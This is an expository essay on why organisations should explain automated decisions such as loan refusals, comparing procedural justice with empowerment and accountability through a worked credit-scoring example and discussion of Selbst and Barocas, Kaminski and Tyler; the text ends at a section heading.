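# Procedural justice as a reason to explain automated decisions, compared with empowerment and accountability

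## What does it mean to explain an automated decision?

An automated decision is one that a computer model makes about a person, wholly or largely by itself. Lenders use such models to grant or refuse credit, employers use them to sort job applications, and public agencies use them to allocate benefits. The person the decision is about, called the decision subject, often learns little beyond the result. Many people think the organisation owes that person an explanation. One reason is procedural justice, or fairness in how an organisation reaches a decision and treats the person, as distinct from the fairness of the result. The strength of this reason depends partly on what counts as an explanation, and the word can mean several different things.

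Take an invented lender that scores every loan application with one formula:

Score = 2 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 10 × years at current address − 30 × missed payments

Anyone who scores 100 or more gets the loan. A hypothetical applicant earns $40,000 a year, has lived at the same address for three years and has missed one payment. The applicant's score is 80 + 30 − 30 = 80, so the lender refuses the loan.

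### Three answers to "why?"

The lender can answer the applicant by staying with this one case. Income brought in 80 points, the address added 30, the missed payment took 30 away, and the total fell 20 short. This is an outcome explanation, an account of why this person got this result. (A popular variant names the smallest change that would have reversed the refusal.)

Even with three inputs, there is more than one way to explain a decision. A lender that wants to name the main factor can use SHAP, a common technique that starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and the person's own score among the inputs. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) gives a loan example in which the average risk is 0.4, recent defaults add 0.3, low income adds 0.2 and a stable job subtracts 0.1. The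 resulting 0.8 is over the lender's limit. For the invented applicant, the result depends on the average used. If the average applicant earns $50,000, has four years at one address and has no missed payments, the average score is 140, which is 60 points above the invented applicant's. The missed payment accounts for 30 of those points, income for 20 and address for 10. If the average applicant earns $60,000 instead, income accounts for 40 points and becomes the main factor. Neither answer is false, since the applicant's file and the formula are the same both times and only the average used for comparison changes.

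A logic explanation gives the rules the model uses to decide all cases. Here, those rules are the formula and the cut-off of 100. With them, the applicant can work out their own score and anyone else's, which an outcome explanation does not allow. An applicant who hears only that the missed payment was the main factor might wrongly conclude that this lender turns away people who miss payments. A neighbour with the same missed payment and the same three years, but an income of $60,000, scores 120 and gets the loan. In their law review article *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) warn that people may be tempted to read a general rule into the reasons for one decision.

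Computer scientists make roughly the same distinction when they call explanations "local" or "global", but their global explanations are often only summaries. Tajouri and colleagues describe a common version that averages the size of each input's contribution over all applicants. This ranks the inputs by their average influence on the model's output, but nobody could calculate a score from the ranking.

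Neither the breakdown of the 80 points nor the formula explains why a missed payment lowers the score by 30 points rather than 10, or why years at an address count at all. For that, the applicant needs a development explanation: an account of the choices people made in building and using the model, which shows why its rules are what they are. In Selbst and Barocas's example of credit scoring, a lender may want as few defaults as possible, as much profit as possible, or to reach people whom other lenders overlook. These goals lead to different models because they affect what developers predict, such as the likelihood of default or the expected profit per applicant, and which data the lender collects. Lenders may also use the predictions differently. One might automatically refuse everyone whose predicted risk of default is over 50 percent, while a local credit union might send everyone between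 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer.

Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, have a similar idea, which they call a design explanation. It covers the goal, how the designers turned that goal into something a computer can measure, and how well the model did in tests. The second part is easy to overlook. In their example, an airline wants to predict which customers it will lose. It could count customers as lost if they brought in no revenue this year, or only if they also did not fly. People who flew only on free promotional tickets are lost under the first definition but not the second, so two models with the same stated goal will treat them differently. A lender must similarly choose what counts as a default.

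### A true explanation and a good reason

Even if the lender gives the applicant all of this honestly and in full, the applicant can still ask why someone who moved house for work three years ago should lose out to someone who never moved. This is a request for a justification, meaning reasons that show the decision is right, rather than a description of how it was made. Tajouri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a refused loan. "Your income is below the threshold" explains the refusal. To justify it, the lender has to defend the threshold, for instance by arguing that it protects borrowers from debts they cannot repay and strikes a reasonable balance between that protection and access to credit.

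Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, makes the same distinction using two terms from the philosophy of science. The "context of discovery" concerns how someone arrived at a result, and the "context of justification" concerns the reasons that support it. Górski objects that technical explanations of credit scores belong to the context of discovery. A borrower may receive the model's exact weights and still not know how those weights bear on their situation, let alone whether the lender should be using them.

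A justification can also fail to explain a decision. As Miller defines it in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good but need not describe the actual decision-making process, so it can cite reasons that had nothing to do with the decision. Tajouri and colleagues imagine an employer whose system rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood. The employer says this supports the local economy, but the real aim may be to keep out people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas. Such a justification can sound persuasive, but an explanation has to be faithful, which means that it correctly reports what produced the decision.

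A faithful explanation sometimes shows that something was wrong with a decision, but Loi and colleagues point out that a list of the inputs can mislead in two ways. A model can disadvantage a racial group even when race is not on the list, because another input, such as postcode, can stand in for it. Conversely, an explanation might show that a loan decision would have gone differently had the applicant been of another race. That looks like discrimination, but the developers may have included race to make the predictions fairer between groups. To judge whether the model is unfair, one has to look at the pattern over many decisions and at what the developers were trying to do.

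The invented applicant might well have repaid the loan, since any lender that relies on predictions will refuse some people who would have paid. Loi and colleagues argue that such a refusal can still be justified if the model serves a defensible goal to a defensible degree and the lender applies it consistently to everyone. Consistency alone is not enough, as they acknowledge, because a lender can apply a discriminatory rule consistently. People would probably disagree most about what counts as "a defensible degree", since those whom the model gets wrong bear the consequences.

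Of the three kinds of explanation, a development explanation comes closest to a justification because it describes the lender's goals and trade-offs. It can state that the lender set the cut-off at 100 to keep defaults low, but it does not establish whether that was a good enough reason to turn people away. *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolářová and Schmude, 2026), a position paper with no new experiment, argues that decision subjects want to know both how a result arose and why it is right, and that developers have mostly explained the first. A good example is the system that Austria's employment agency planned for rating how employable jobseekers were. A jobseeker might reasonably ask whether a wrong rating could do harm, and a list of inputs and weights would not answer that.

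### Why learned models are harder to explain

The loan formula is short enough to write on a card. To build a machine learning model, developers instead give a program the records of many past borrowers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions fit what those borrowers went on to do. Nobody decides that a missed payment should lower a score by 30 points. The finished model may take in thousands of inputs, and Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter note in *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019) that it may contain millions of values that depend on one another.

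A formula can be hard to follow because it is irregular, as well as because it is large. The invented formula is regular. Every extra thousand dollars adds 2 points, whether the applicant earns $20,000 or $200,000. More income never lowers the score, and a small change in income never changes the score sharply. Selbst and Barocas describe a real credit scorecard, from decades ago, that had none of this regularity. Applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months got 39 points. Those who had lived there from six months to a year and five months got 30, and those who had lived there from a year and a half to three years and five months got 27. Only those who had stayed at least seven and a half years got 39 again. The invented applicant, after three years in one place, would have got 27 points, fewer than someone who had moved in a week earlier.

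In a learned model, the effect of one input can depend on several others. Mittelstadt and colleagues borrow an example about insects. A person told that a creature has six legs and four wings thinks it is a bee. Hearing that it has three wings changes nothing, because the person assumes it lost one. Two wings would suggest a fly, but it would take both eight legs and no wings to suggest a spider. No single number can sensibly describe how much the judgment depends on the legs or on the wings. A missed payment in a learned credit model may be similar, serious for an applicant with a short record and nearly irrelevant for another, with thousands of such dependencies operating at once.

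One response is to build a simpler model. Another is to keep the complex model and approximate it. A technique called LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula may describe the model quite well for people very similar to this applicant and badly for everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare such approximations to Newton's physics, which is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. Engineers know where Newton's physics fails, but a refused applicant who receives a simple formula generally doesn't know where it stops being accurate.

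Short lists of "main factors" also have problems. If hundreds of inputs each contribute a little, the lender must either leave most of them out or provide a list too long to use. Inputs that tend to move together, such as income and credit score, are also hard to rank. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. On a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, the order of correlated inputs flipped 40 percent of the time across five trained models. Pooling 25 models eliminated the flips, but the pooled ranking no longer explains the particular model that refused the applicant. In a set of Lending Club loans, however, the correlated inputs differed so much in importance that their order stayed stable.

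### Rules nobody can follow and rules that make no sense

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that people cannot follow them. Separately, they call a model nonintuitive when people can state the pattern it relies on but cannot make sense of why that pattern should hold.

The loan formula becomes nonintuitive if we add 20 points for applicants who installed their own web browser instead of using the one that came with the computer. The formula still fits on a card, and the invented applicant, with such a browser, would now score exactly 100 and get the loan. But browsers have no obvious connection to repaying debts. Selbst and Barocas discuss a similar finding, that employees who had installed their own browser stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company involved suggested that these were people who make active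 choices, which may be right, but an explanation like that is easy to come up with and hard to check.

Sometimes intuition is enough to judge a relationship that a model has learned. Researchers found that a model for predicting complications from pneumonia linked asthma to a lower risk of death. The pattern in the records was real, because patients with asthma watched their breathing, came to hospital sooner and got faster, closer care. Anyone who knows a little about asthma could see that treating it as a sign of safety would be a mistake. Selbst and Barocas observe that if the model had singled out skin cancer instead, even a specialist would not have known how to interpret the link.

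The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A clear description of the rules remedies inscrutability, but it doesn't help with the browser points, which were clear from the start. For those, the lender would need to give a development explanation. It might report that defaults went up when it tried the formula without the browser term, and that it found no more ordinary input that predicted defaults as well. The link between browser and default would remain unexplained, but outsiders could assess the lender's reasons for using it.

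Which of these explanations a lender should give depends on why it owes one. Selbst and Barocas group the usual reasons into three rationales. The inherent-value rationale is that the lender owes applicants an explanation out of respect for them as people, whether or not they use it. Procedural justice is the most practical form of this view. The empowerment rationale is that explanations help people get a better result or challenge a wrong one. The accountability rationale is that explanations let others judge whether the basis of the lender's decisions is justified, and respond if it is not.

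Empowerment, accountability and procedural justice can call for different explanations. An applicant who hopes to qualify next year would get a lot of use from the formula but little from the lender's records of how it chose a cut-off of 100. Someone who wants to judge the lender's whole practice needs those records. It is harder to say what respect for the applicant requires. It might be the full formula, or a short, honest answer from a person who has read the file.

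## What did Selbst and Barocas argue?

Selbst and Barocas doubted that respect for the applicant could determine which explanation a lender should give, and they set that rationale aside in under two pages. Most of their 2018 article is about whether explaining a model lets anyone judge if its rules are justified. They concluded that it often doesn't, and that developers should also have to record why they built the model the way they did.

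At the time, lawyers and computer scientists were mostly asking which explanations would be useful and which were technically possible. American credit law required lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seemed to require a description of the system's logic. Computer scientists had techniques for producing both. But a lender could comply with either law, using the best techniques available, without saying why its model had those rules and not others. To see whether that mattered, Selbst and Barocas looked at why people wanted explanations.

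### Wanting an explanation for its own sake

Selbst and Barocas see a "fundamental difference" between wanting an explanation for its own sake and wanting one to serve "specific empowerment or accountability goals". Suppose the applicant whom the invented lender refused is about to emigrate, will never apply there again, has no mistake to correct and does not plan to tell anyone about the refusal. An explanation would not help this person get a loan, and nobody else would learn anything from it. Anyone who thinks the lender still owes the applicant an explanation must have a reason other than its usefulness.

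Selbst and Barocas turn to writers on bureaucracy to show what that reason might be. In Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*, a faceless bureaucracy makes momentous decisions about people who neither understand those decisions nor have a say in them. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove calls this dehumanizing, because people with no meaningful part in a decision are powerless and vulnerable. David Luban, Alan Strudler and David Wasserman argue that the law's legitimacy rests on the common good, and that a central part of the common good is "the moral intelligibility of our lives".

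These writers support a duty to explain to different degrees. Solove objects to people's lack of participation, and a lender could explain its decision perfectly without ever having let the applicant speak. Luban and his co-authors find the horror of bureaucracy in people not knowing what doing their duty may involve, which describes a clerk who processes refusals at least as well as someone who receives one. Kafka's characters lack both understanding and a say, so we cannot tell from the novel which matters more.

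Selbst and Barocas then connect procedural justice to what they call the personhood rationale, the view that people deserve explanations because of their autonomy, their dignity and their standing as persons. To the extent that this rationale can become "a more actionable legal issue", they write, it "is reflected in the concept of 'procedural justice'". They do not say that everyone who wants an explanation wants a fair procedure, and a fair procedure may not give people everything they want from an explanation. An applicant might agree that the lender's procedure was entirely fair and still want to understand a refusal that lost them a house.

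Selbst and Barocas use "procedural justice" to mean the quality of a legal system that shows respect for the people in it, perhaps through transparency, consistency or even politeness. They take the idea from Tom Tyler, whose research found that people can regard a proceeding as fair even when it goes against them. Tyler also argues that a legal system needs this quality because people who think it treats them fairly will obey the law voluntarily. Selbst and Barocas extend this idea to automated decisions, which they say can "presumably" be justified only if people accept them, rather than merely having them imposed.

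This step brings in a different kind of reason, because voluntary obedience is an important benefit of fair treatment, and the rationale was supposed to hold regardless of any benefit. If refused applicants cooperated just as much without explanations, Tyler's argument for giving explanations would weaken, but the argument from respect would be unaffected. "Accept" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that applicants do accept a decision or that they would have good reason to. A soothing letter that explains nothing might stop applicants from complaining without giving them a good reason to accept the decision.

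### Why they set it aside

Selbst and Barocas say that explanation clearly has inherent value, but they find this value hard to administer, quantify and compare with other concerns. It does not automatically outweigh accuracy or fairness when explanation conflicts with them, and it gives little guidance on what type of explanation to provide. They say they lack the space and expertise to address the argument adequately, and they treat it as a separate concern, parallel to their own.

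Requiring explanations can conflict with accuracy. Suppose the invented lender could replace its formula with a learned model that nobody can follow, and would then wrongly refuse 40 of every 1,000 applicants instead of 60. Respect for persons gives the lender no way to weigh those 20 loans against explanations for all 1,000 applicants. But such conflicts may be rarer than people think. Selbst and Barocas describe the trade-off between clarity and accuracy as conventional wisdom among practitioners, and note that other researchers have found no rigorous studies supporting it. One standard method can make a model both simpler and more accurate by dropping factors whose apparent influence is probably due to chance.

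Nearly everything the law protects, including privacy and equal treatment, is hard to quantify and sometimes has to give way, so these are weak reasons to leave out the value of explanation. The lack of guidance is a more serious problem, because anyone drafting a duty to explain has to say what the explanation must contain. But Selbst and Barocas assert this lack in a single sentence, shortly after saying that they could not examine the matter properly, so it seems fairer to read them as leaving the question open than as showing that it has no answer.

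### Learning the rules in order to follow them

Selbst and Barocas give more attention to empowerment. By 2018 much of the newest research was meant to show people how to get a different result, including work on counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would have reversed a decision. Selbst and Barocas agree that this work has value, but they object that its goal is limited to making sure people know "the rules of the game so they can play it better".

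The invented applicant has 80 points and needs 100. The lender could truthfully say that two more years at the same address would be enough, and the applicant might then turn down a better job in another city to stay. If the lender uses the version of the formula that gives 20 points for installing a browser, the applicant can qualify right away by downloading one, even though the download doesn't make repayment more likely. In both cases the explanation tells the applicant how to qualify, but nobody has asked whether years at an address or a choice of browser should count.

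Selbst and Barocas argue that this approach also moves responsibility for bad results from the people who design the system to the people it affects. Once the lender has told the applicant what to change, a second refusal looks like the applicant's fault. They compare this to privacy notices. A company tells people what it will do with their data, and the law then treats what follows as their choice, even though the company has far more power over the outcome.

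A lender can tell applicants what to change and also defend its rules, so the objection is not a reason to withhold such advice. The objection applies best to recourse, where the applicant changes something to do better next time. In contestation, where the applicant tries to overturn the decision, it applies only in some cases. An applicant who proves that a "missed" payment arrived on time still takes the rules as given. Selbst and Barocas point out that an applicant who instead challenges a rule as unlawful probably needs to know the model's logic as well as the smallest change that would have helped.

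### From knowing a rule to judging it

Selbst and Barocas accept the aim of the accountability rationale, which is to determine whether the rules are justified, but they question how it is supposed to work. They quote the law professor Pauline Kim, who argues that if people can interpret a model, they can at least discuss whether it relies on acceptable things, and that otherwise they cannot even begin. In every example Selbst and Barocas examine, the explanation identifies what the model relies on, and listeners use their common sense to judge whether that is acceptable.

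One example is the pneumonia model, which misleadingly linked asthma with safety. Rich Caruana and his colleagues, who reported the case, concluded that developers should keep models simple enough for experts to check against what they know. In a second example, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues used the approximation technique LIME to examine a model that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They found that the model relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background.

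People see at once that this is a mistake because they recognise snow, know it isn't part of a wolf, and can easily imagine that photographers find wolves in snowier places. But Selbst and Barocas admit that while writing this passage, they disagreed about which animal was in the snow until they looked it up. They suspect the story would have been just as convincing with the animals swapped, in which case finding it convincing is poor evidence that it is true.

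Common sense explains much less about the link between employees' browsers and how long they stay. Kim thinks it should be illegal to use a hiring model that disadvantages a protected group, such as a racial minority, if nobody can sensibly explain the link it relies on. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich propose something similar for an imaginary employer whose model selects people by their taste in music, which correlates with both job performance and membership of a protected group. They say a court should presume that the model has learned to detect the group unless the employer can show otherwise. Selbst and Barocas reply that some unmeasured trait might explain both the taste and the performance, and that this trait might be legitimate to select for.

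Engineers and lawyers therefore treat strange rules in opposite ways. Caruana's and Ribeiro's approach removes rules that are obviously wrong and keeps the rest, while Kim, Grimmelmann and Westreich would keep rules that obviously make sense and presume against the rest. The engineers' approach would keep the browser rule, and the lawyers' would probably reject it, at least if it disadvantages a protected group. Neither approach establishes whether the rule is a good one.

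Selbst and Barocas want to keep using common sense to judge models. A model can reflect only the records used to build it, while people can draw on a lifetime of other experience. Social scientists also distrust a measure that seems unrelated to what they want to measure. But people sometimes reject true findings because they are unfamiliar, and accept false ones because they fit what they already believed. Common sense is least useful for judging patterns nobody would have thought of, and finding such patterns is the main attraction of machine learning.

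Selbst and Barocas argue that allowing only rules based on causes rather than correlations, as some critics propose, would not help much, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as baffling. Mood, sleep and food all affect what people do. Even if a careful experiment proved that some odd detail of applicants' lives causes them to repay their debts, they would be no better able to judge whether a lender should use it.

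The examples show that common sense can fail, but not how often. Several, including the musical employer, are hypothetical. Selbst and Barocas also note that credit models tend to use information with an intuitive link to default, such as past payments, probably because the law has long required lenders to give reasons. Common sense may therefore work reasonably well in lending for now. It should work less well in fields where developers can use whatever information predicts best.

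### Two things people call intuition

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas criticise the reliance on intuition, in the sense of common sense, to judge models. People rely on it when they decide that snow is a bad way to recognise a wolf. Many people also have an intuition that someone whom a computer refuses deserves to know why. The title is easy to misread as referring to that intuition, which Selbst and Barocas do not argue is mistaken.

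Selbst and Barocas call a model "nonintuitive" when people cannot begin to reason about it using common sense, just as most people have no expectation about how browsers relate to loans. They chose the word over two more familiar ones. "Counterintuitive" suggests the opposite of what one expects, as when a lender discovers that people with higher incomes default more. "Unintuitive" suggests something unexpected that is easy to understand once someone explains it.

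Selbst and Barocas's criticism of intuition doesn't show that people are wrong to feel that lenders owe them an explanation. Intuition can mislead people about whether browser choice predicts repayment, but that is a factual matter that a lender can check against its records. Whether the applicant deserves an explanation is a moral question that records can't settle, and Selbst and Barocas left that argument to others. The feeling could still be wrong, but not for the reasons they give. Someone who feels very strongly that the lender owes them the formula also may not understand it when it arrives.

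### Making developers show their work

If a description of the rules cannot show that they are justified, Selbst and Barocas suggest turning to the people who made them. They want developers to record the choices that a development explanation covers, including the constraints they worked under.

Some of this would not appear in the model itself. Lenders once worked with borrowers over the whole life of a loan to make sure they repaid, and banks first adopted credit scores to cut the cost of that work. A lender that returned to the old practice would probably have to charge higher interest and might lose customers to cheaper rivals. An applicant could study the formula without learning that the lender had a choice between scoring applicants and helping borrowers repay.

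How the output is used can matter even more. Chicago used a model to predict which 400 people were most likely to be involved in violent crime in a given year. The city sought funding by promising these people more social services, but it only put them under surveillance. A lender could similarly use an ordinary prediction of default to find people in neglected neighbourhoods who will put up with inflated interest rates. Selbst and Barocas point out that anyone can condemn this as predatory without looking at the model.

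They describe two ways for outsiders to see the records. One is a public "algorithmic impact statement", modelled on the environmental impact statements that American agencies have had to write since 1970. Developers would set out the options they rejected, including doing nothing, predict the effects of each, and let the public comment on a draft. The other is to keep the records private until a regulator or a court needs them, since companies may not want to publish their strategy.

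A hypothetical lawsuit shows what the records could add. Journalists find that a lender's model, which uses social media data, disadvantages Black applicants, and some rejected applicants sue. The lender's engineer can't say why the data predict default, only that they do. Under either Kim's rule or Grimmelmann and Westreich's, the lender loses at this point. With good records, the engineer might show that the team tested the model with and without the social media data, and that including the data reduced the racial disparity. A rule against strange data would have kept the disparity larger. Or the records might show that more familiar data would have worked equally well but cost too much to collect, a weaker defence that a court would have to weigh. Selbst and Barocas add that the engineer might have satisfied the stricter rule by making up a story, for instance that people with bad credit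 have friends with bad credit.

This proposal asks people to judge something they are better at judging. Few people have any feel for how social media relates to debt, but most can follow "we tried it without, and the disparity got worse". Selbst and Barocas concede that some models will remain puzzling even with full records. Developers also write the records themselves, and they can invent a flattering motive as easily as a story about browsers. It would help to question them under oath and to ask mainly for test results, which are harder to make up than reasons.

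The readers of these records would mostly be regulators, courts and the interested public. A refused applicant would have to find and read the published statement, or sue. Documentation therefore addresses the accountability problem but does little for someone who wants to understand what happened to them. Kaminski and Malgieri (2019), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments under the GDPR*, argue that the debate about a right to explanation has been too narrow, and that organisations should use the impact assessments the GDPR already requires to produce "multi-layered explanations" of their systems.

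Applicants may want to hear the developers' reasons. Kolářová and Schmude report that people perceive decision systems as "hand puppets" of the institutions behind them, and take a system to embody its owner's intentions and values. If this is right, an applicant who asks "why?" is asking the lender, and respecting the applicant might require, among other things, explaining the lender's choices. Selbst and Barocas do not pursue this possibility because they set respect aside before discussing documentation.

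### What the article gives up by leaving out government

In a footnote to their list of rationales, Selbst and Barocas mention due process and the rule of law as a fourth. Among other things, these require a government to follow fair procedures when it makes decisions about people. Selbst and Barocas leave this rationale out because it concerns governments, and their article is about private companies. This makes some sense, since a benefits agency is often the only place a person can go, while a refused borrower can try another lender.

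Still, the omission weakens their case against the inherent value of explanation. Courts have worked longest on what a fair procedure must include, such as notice, reasons and a hearing, in due process law. Selbst and Barocas complain that inherent value offers little guidance, but they exclude the body of law most likely to supply some. Not all of that guidance would come from respect, because due process also protects people from mistakes. Much of their support for inherent value also comes from the exercise of public power. Kafka's novel is about a court, and they define procedural justice as a quality of a legal system. They apply these ideas to private lending without arguing that the same moral force carries over.

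### Kaminski's three concerns

In *Binary Governance*, Kaminski (2019) proposes due process rights for individuals even when the decision is about credit or a job. Like Selbst and Barocas, Kaminski finds three kinds of concern: dignitary concerns about protecting people's dignity and autonomy, justificatory concerns about whether an algorithm's reasoning is legitimate, and instrumental concerns about preventing problems such as error and bias.

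The two lists are similar, but Kaminski gives reasons to regulate algorithmic decisions, while Selbst and Barocas give reasons to explain them. Sorting some complaints the invented applicant might make shows where the categories match and differ.

| Complaint | Selbst and Barocas | Kaminski |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The lender never told me why." | Inherent value | Dignitary |
| "A computer should not be deciding this." | No category | Dignitary |
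| "What would I have to change?" | Empowerment | No category of its own |
| "I made the payment they say I missed." | Empowerment | Instrumental |
| "Years at an address should not count." | Accountability | Justificatory |
| "The formula refuses more people of my race." | Accountability | Instrumental |

The objection that a computer is making the decision is a reason to regulate automated decisions but not to explain them, since even with a perfect explanation, a computer would still have made the decision. Wikibase Personal data's wiki page of passages from *Binary Governance* lists this objection as one of three concerns about dignity and describes it as largely European. Another is that sorting people into categories fails to treat them as individuals. The third is about autonomy, because profiling can narrow people's choices and companies that do it secretly can manipulate them. Explanations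 would help most with the secrecy.

Selbst and Barocas use "instrumental" to mean helping individuals get a different result, while Kaminski uses it to mean preventing error and bias across a whole system. Justificatory concerns are similar to the accountability rationale, but the passages on Wikibase Personal data connect them to the rule of law, which Selbst and Barocas had left out.

The larger disagreement is over what to do about dignity. Kaminski argues that no single approach can address all three concerns, and that only individual rights can fully address the dignitary and justificatory ones. Kaminski therefore proposes combining individual rights with regulation of whole systems. A lender could then owe the applicant an answer and a regulator its records, and neither document would have to serve both purposes. Respect would no longer have to guide the whole scheme, which removes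 one reason for setting it aside. However, the proposal does not specify what the answer to the applicant should contain, so the complaint about guidance still stands.

Explanations given to individuals could also help with accountability. A single refused applicant cannot tell whether a lender refuses more people of one race, but journalists or campaigners could collect many people's explanations and look for a pattern. According to the passages on Wikibase Personal data, this is possible but slow and costly.

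### Barocas on respect, five years later

Barocas later gave respect a larger role in his argument. In the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) describe a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach applied this rule consistently, it would be arbitrary because it does nothing to produce a fast team. American law often requires governments to have good reasons for their rules but frequently leaves companies free to decide badly. Barocas and his coauthors argue that when the stakes are high enough, companies also bear some burden of justifying how they decide, "out of respect for the interests of people affected by these decisions". Being able to try another employer or lender may do little to reduce that burden.

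Respect requires something fairly definite here, whereas it gave little guidance in the 2018 article. Even if the coach explained the sneaker rule fully and politely to every runner, he or she would still fail to respect them, because they deserve a rule with good reasons behind it. This brings respect close to the accountability rationale. The requirement also depends on the stakes. Barocas and colleagues see little need for a bank to let customers contest its fraud-detection model, since US law generally limits a cardholder's loss to $50 and the bank pays for most of the errors.

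The chapter does not cite the 2018 article or withdraw that article's conclusion, and the two are compatible. A company could justify its rules to a regulator and never write to the people it refuses. But Barocas and colleagues also worry that automation makes people feel that an institution does not think they are worth hearing. They describe a system for deciding who should get a caregiver from the state. Its form had a field for foot problems. An assessor visited one person and recorded no foot problems because the person was an amputee. An explanation of the result might have revealed the absurdity, but the form would still have had no place to correct it.

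## Why would procedural justice call for explanations?

Selbst and Barocas took the idea of procedural justice from the psychologist Tom Tyler and used it to support the moral claim that people deserve explanations out of respect. But Tyler studies what people regard as fair, and philosophers have separate theories of what a fair procedure requires. Both offer some support for a duty to explain. The support from psychology is less direct than one might expect, because the founders of research on procedural justice did not list explanations among the things that make a procedure fair.

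### How people judge a procedure

Research on perceived procedural justice, meaning how fair people judge a procedure to be, goes back to the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker. In 1975 they proposed that people's satisfaction with the result of a dispute depends on how fair they think the process was, as well as on who won. Their theory centres on the distinction between process control, which is control over the opportunity to present evidence, and decision control, which is control over the final decision (Tyler, *What Is Procedural Justice?*, 1988). In an American trial, the judge or jury has decision control, but the parties have a lot of process control because their lawyers choose and question witnesses.

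Thibaut and Walker recommended process control only for some disputes. As Sevier recounts in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure* (2019), their later article "A Theory of Procedure" named truth and justice as the main aims of settling legal disputes. They would let a neutral outsider control both the evidence and the decision when the parties disagree about a fact, but would leave the evidence to the parties when their interests conflict. A loan refusal involves both kinds of dispute. Whether the applicant would repay is a question of fact, while how much risk the lender should accept to give people a chance is a question on which their interests conflict. The theory gives the applicant no obvious claim to a say on the factual question.

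In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a different list. His six rules require consistency between people and over time, protection against bias, accurate decisions, a way to correct mistakes, representation of the people affected, and conformity with ordinary moral standards. A lender could follow the first five without giving refused applicants any reasons. Whether that would break the sixth depends on whether morality requires giving reasons, which is the point in dispute.

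Tyler tested both lists on people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. In the spring of 1984, interviewers telephoned a random sample of people in Chicago and completed 1,575 interviews. Of the people interviewed, 733 had done so in the past year, and Tyler dropped 81 whose contact had been too slight to analyse. Of the remaining 652, nearly half (47 percent) had called the police for help. Officers had stopped 31 percent, and 23 percent had been to court. Interviewers asked them, for example, how much opportunity they had been given to present their case before the authorities decided.

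Seven things contributed independently to people's judgments of fairness: whether the authorities tried to be fair, were honest, followed ethical principles, let people state their case, made good decisions, offered a way to correct errors and avoided bias. Consistency was not among them, although four earlier studies had found it to be the most important of Leventhal's rules. One likely reason is that someone whom the police stop once has little idea how they treat anyone else. A refused borrower also has little idea how the lender treats other applicants. A logic explanation would help, because the borrower could use it to work out how the lender would have scored a neighbour.

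The Chicago study was a survey, so it cannot establish that honesty or a chance to speak caused people to think a procedure was fair. People who were pleased afterward may have rated everything about the encounter more favorably. Tyler also found that the meaning of fairness varied with the situation, though not with the kind of person, so these results may not apply to loans.

Other studies examined how much procedure matters compared with the result. For *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, Tyler interviewed defendants from traffic and misdemeanour courts. Once he accounted for perceived fairness, case outcomes explained nothing more about defendants' attitudes to judges and courts. However, "fairness" here included the fairness of the outcome as well as of the procedure. *Procedural justice in felony cases* extended the research to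 defendants with much more at stake.

### A sign of where one stands

Thibaut and Walker thought that people want process control because it helps them get a fair result. In 1988, Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind suggested another explanation, that people treat the way an authority deals with them as a sign of their standing in a group. An official who won't listen to people seems to think they count for little, and this hurts even if listening would not have changed the result.

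Some experiments support this. In 1983 Lind and colleagues placed 119 students in what looked like a conflict with other students. They varied how much the students could influence the hearing, whether the decision was binding, and whether the students won. Students with more influence over the hearing judged the procedure fairer, whether or not the decision was binding. In 1990 Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether being heard matters even when it can't affect the decision. They let some students comment on a work target only after the experimenter had set it. These students rated the procedure as fairer than did students who could not comment at all, but less fair than did students who spoke beforehand, so people seem to want both influence and recognition.

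Explanations might work in the same way. A lender that gives its reasons treats the applicant as someone whose understanding matters, but so does one that apologises courteously or answers the phone. In *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, Tyler and a co-author summarise the field and divide judgments of fairness into those about decision-making, which cover voice and neutrality, and those about personal treatment, which cover trust and respect. An explanation could give someone evidence of neutrality or a reason for trust, but the scheme does not include explanation as a separate element.

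Organisational psychologists who study fairness at work often treat explanations as separate from procedural justice. A widely used questionnaire that Jason Colquitt published in 2001 has separate questions for procedural justice and "informational justice". The procedural questions cover, for instance, whether people could express their views, whether the procedure was consistent, and whether they could appeal. The informational questions cover whether the person in charge was candid and gave reasonable, thorough and timely explanations.

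Evidence that a chance to speak makes people accept bad news concerns procedural justice in Colquitt's narrow sense, and it does not show that explanations have the same effect. A researcher who asked refused applicants only the questions about procedural justice could also miss much of an explanation's effect on them. To find out whether explanations make automated decisions seem fairer, researchers have to test explanations directly, as later experiments have done.

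A critic could use this evidence to argue that people care more about being heard than about receiving an explanation. Representation is the only criterion that Thibaut and Walker's theory shares with Leventhal's, and it appeared again in the Chicago findings. If the critic is right, the lender might do better to hire staff who listen than to write explanations.

The critic is probably right about what the older evidence supports, but explaining and listening are hard to separate in practice. An applicant who knows only that the lender refused has nothing useful to say in reply. If the lender adds that a missed payment lowered the score by 30 points, the applicant can answer that the bank lost the cheque. After a hearing, the reasons for the decision are also often the only way to find out whether anyone considered what the person said. But these points don't justify explaining without listening.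 The assessor who recorded no foot problems for an amputee could have explained the form well and still not have listened. The psychological evidence therefore supports giving an explanation together with a chance to answer it.

### Cakes, trials and bets

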